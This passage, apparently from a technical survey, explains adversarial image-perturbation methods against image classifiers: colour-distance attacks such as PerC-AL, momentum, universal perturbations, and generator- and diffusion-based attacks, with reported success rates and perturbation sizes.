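An attack can also use colour to hide its changes. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) adds noise of up to 15 levels to a bright green patch. The noise is visible when added to the green channel but not when added to the blue one, although its L2 and L∞ norms are the same. The paper therefore measures changes with CIEDE2000, a formula fitted to human judgements of colour differences.

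One of their attacks replaces the L2 penalty in the Carlini–Wagner attack with this colour distance. A faster version, PerC-AL, alternates between moving along the gradient of the classification loss when the label is still correct and reducing the colour distance when it is wrong. It rounds the image to whole levels after every step.

The ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack and the colour version both always succeeded on Inception v3 when run for nine rounds of 1,000 steps. The colour version lowered the total colour distance by 41%, from 114.4 to 67.8, but raised the L2 norm from 0.92 to 1.22 and the largest change from 8.5 levels to 15.6. With three rounds of 100 steps, the colour version more than doubled the L2 norm and lowered the colour distance by only 6%.

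According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people generally can't see a CIEDE2000 difference below 1 and can see one between 1 and 2 only if they look closely. The totals above combine 89,401 pixels, so dividing them by the square root of that number gives typical differences of 0.38 and 0.23 per pixel, both well below 1. The improvement therefore matters mainly where the changes are concentrated. Zhao and colleagues say the benefit may be small for small perturbations and is greater when the attack must make the classifier confidently wrong.

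### When to generate a new image instead

Momentum has the fewest drawbacks of these changes. It needs no extra gradients and didn't lower MI-FGSM's success on the surrogate, though it can make the perturbation larger within the budget. Averaging over transformed copies multiplies the computation, and using several surrogates requires several networks. A universal perturbation needs no gradient for a new image, but it has to be much larger. Its L2 budget of 2,000 is about 4% of an average image's norm, while DeepFool's perturbations for GoogLeNet averaged 0.19%. Even at about 20 times that size, the universal perturbation left 18% of GoogLeNet's labels unchanged. Limits on frequency and colour make the changes less visible, but they lower success a little or allow a larger norm.

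Attackers can combine these methods or train a network, called a generator, to produce the perturbation in one pass. One generator, LTP, averaged 73.0% on the 12 targets in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Training takes time, so a generator is most useful to someone with many images to alter.

A larger change is to generate the adversarial image itself. DiffAttack edits the image's representation inside a diffusion model, so it controls individual pixels only indirectly. It averaged 44.5% on the 12 targets, more than MI-FGSM but slightly less than DIM and about half of OPS's average, so transfer alone is a poor reason to choose it. Wang and colleagues find that such methods tend to produce more natural-looking changes. These methods therefore suit someone who needs to preserve the picture's general content but doesn't need every pixel to stay close to the original.

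A perturbation is still better for measuring robust accuracy, because that requires a stated budget, and for restoring the original image exactly, which CloakDiff could not do.
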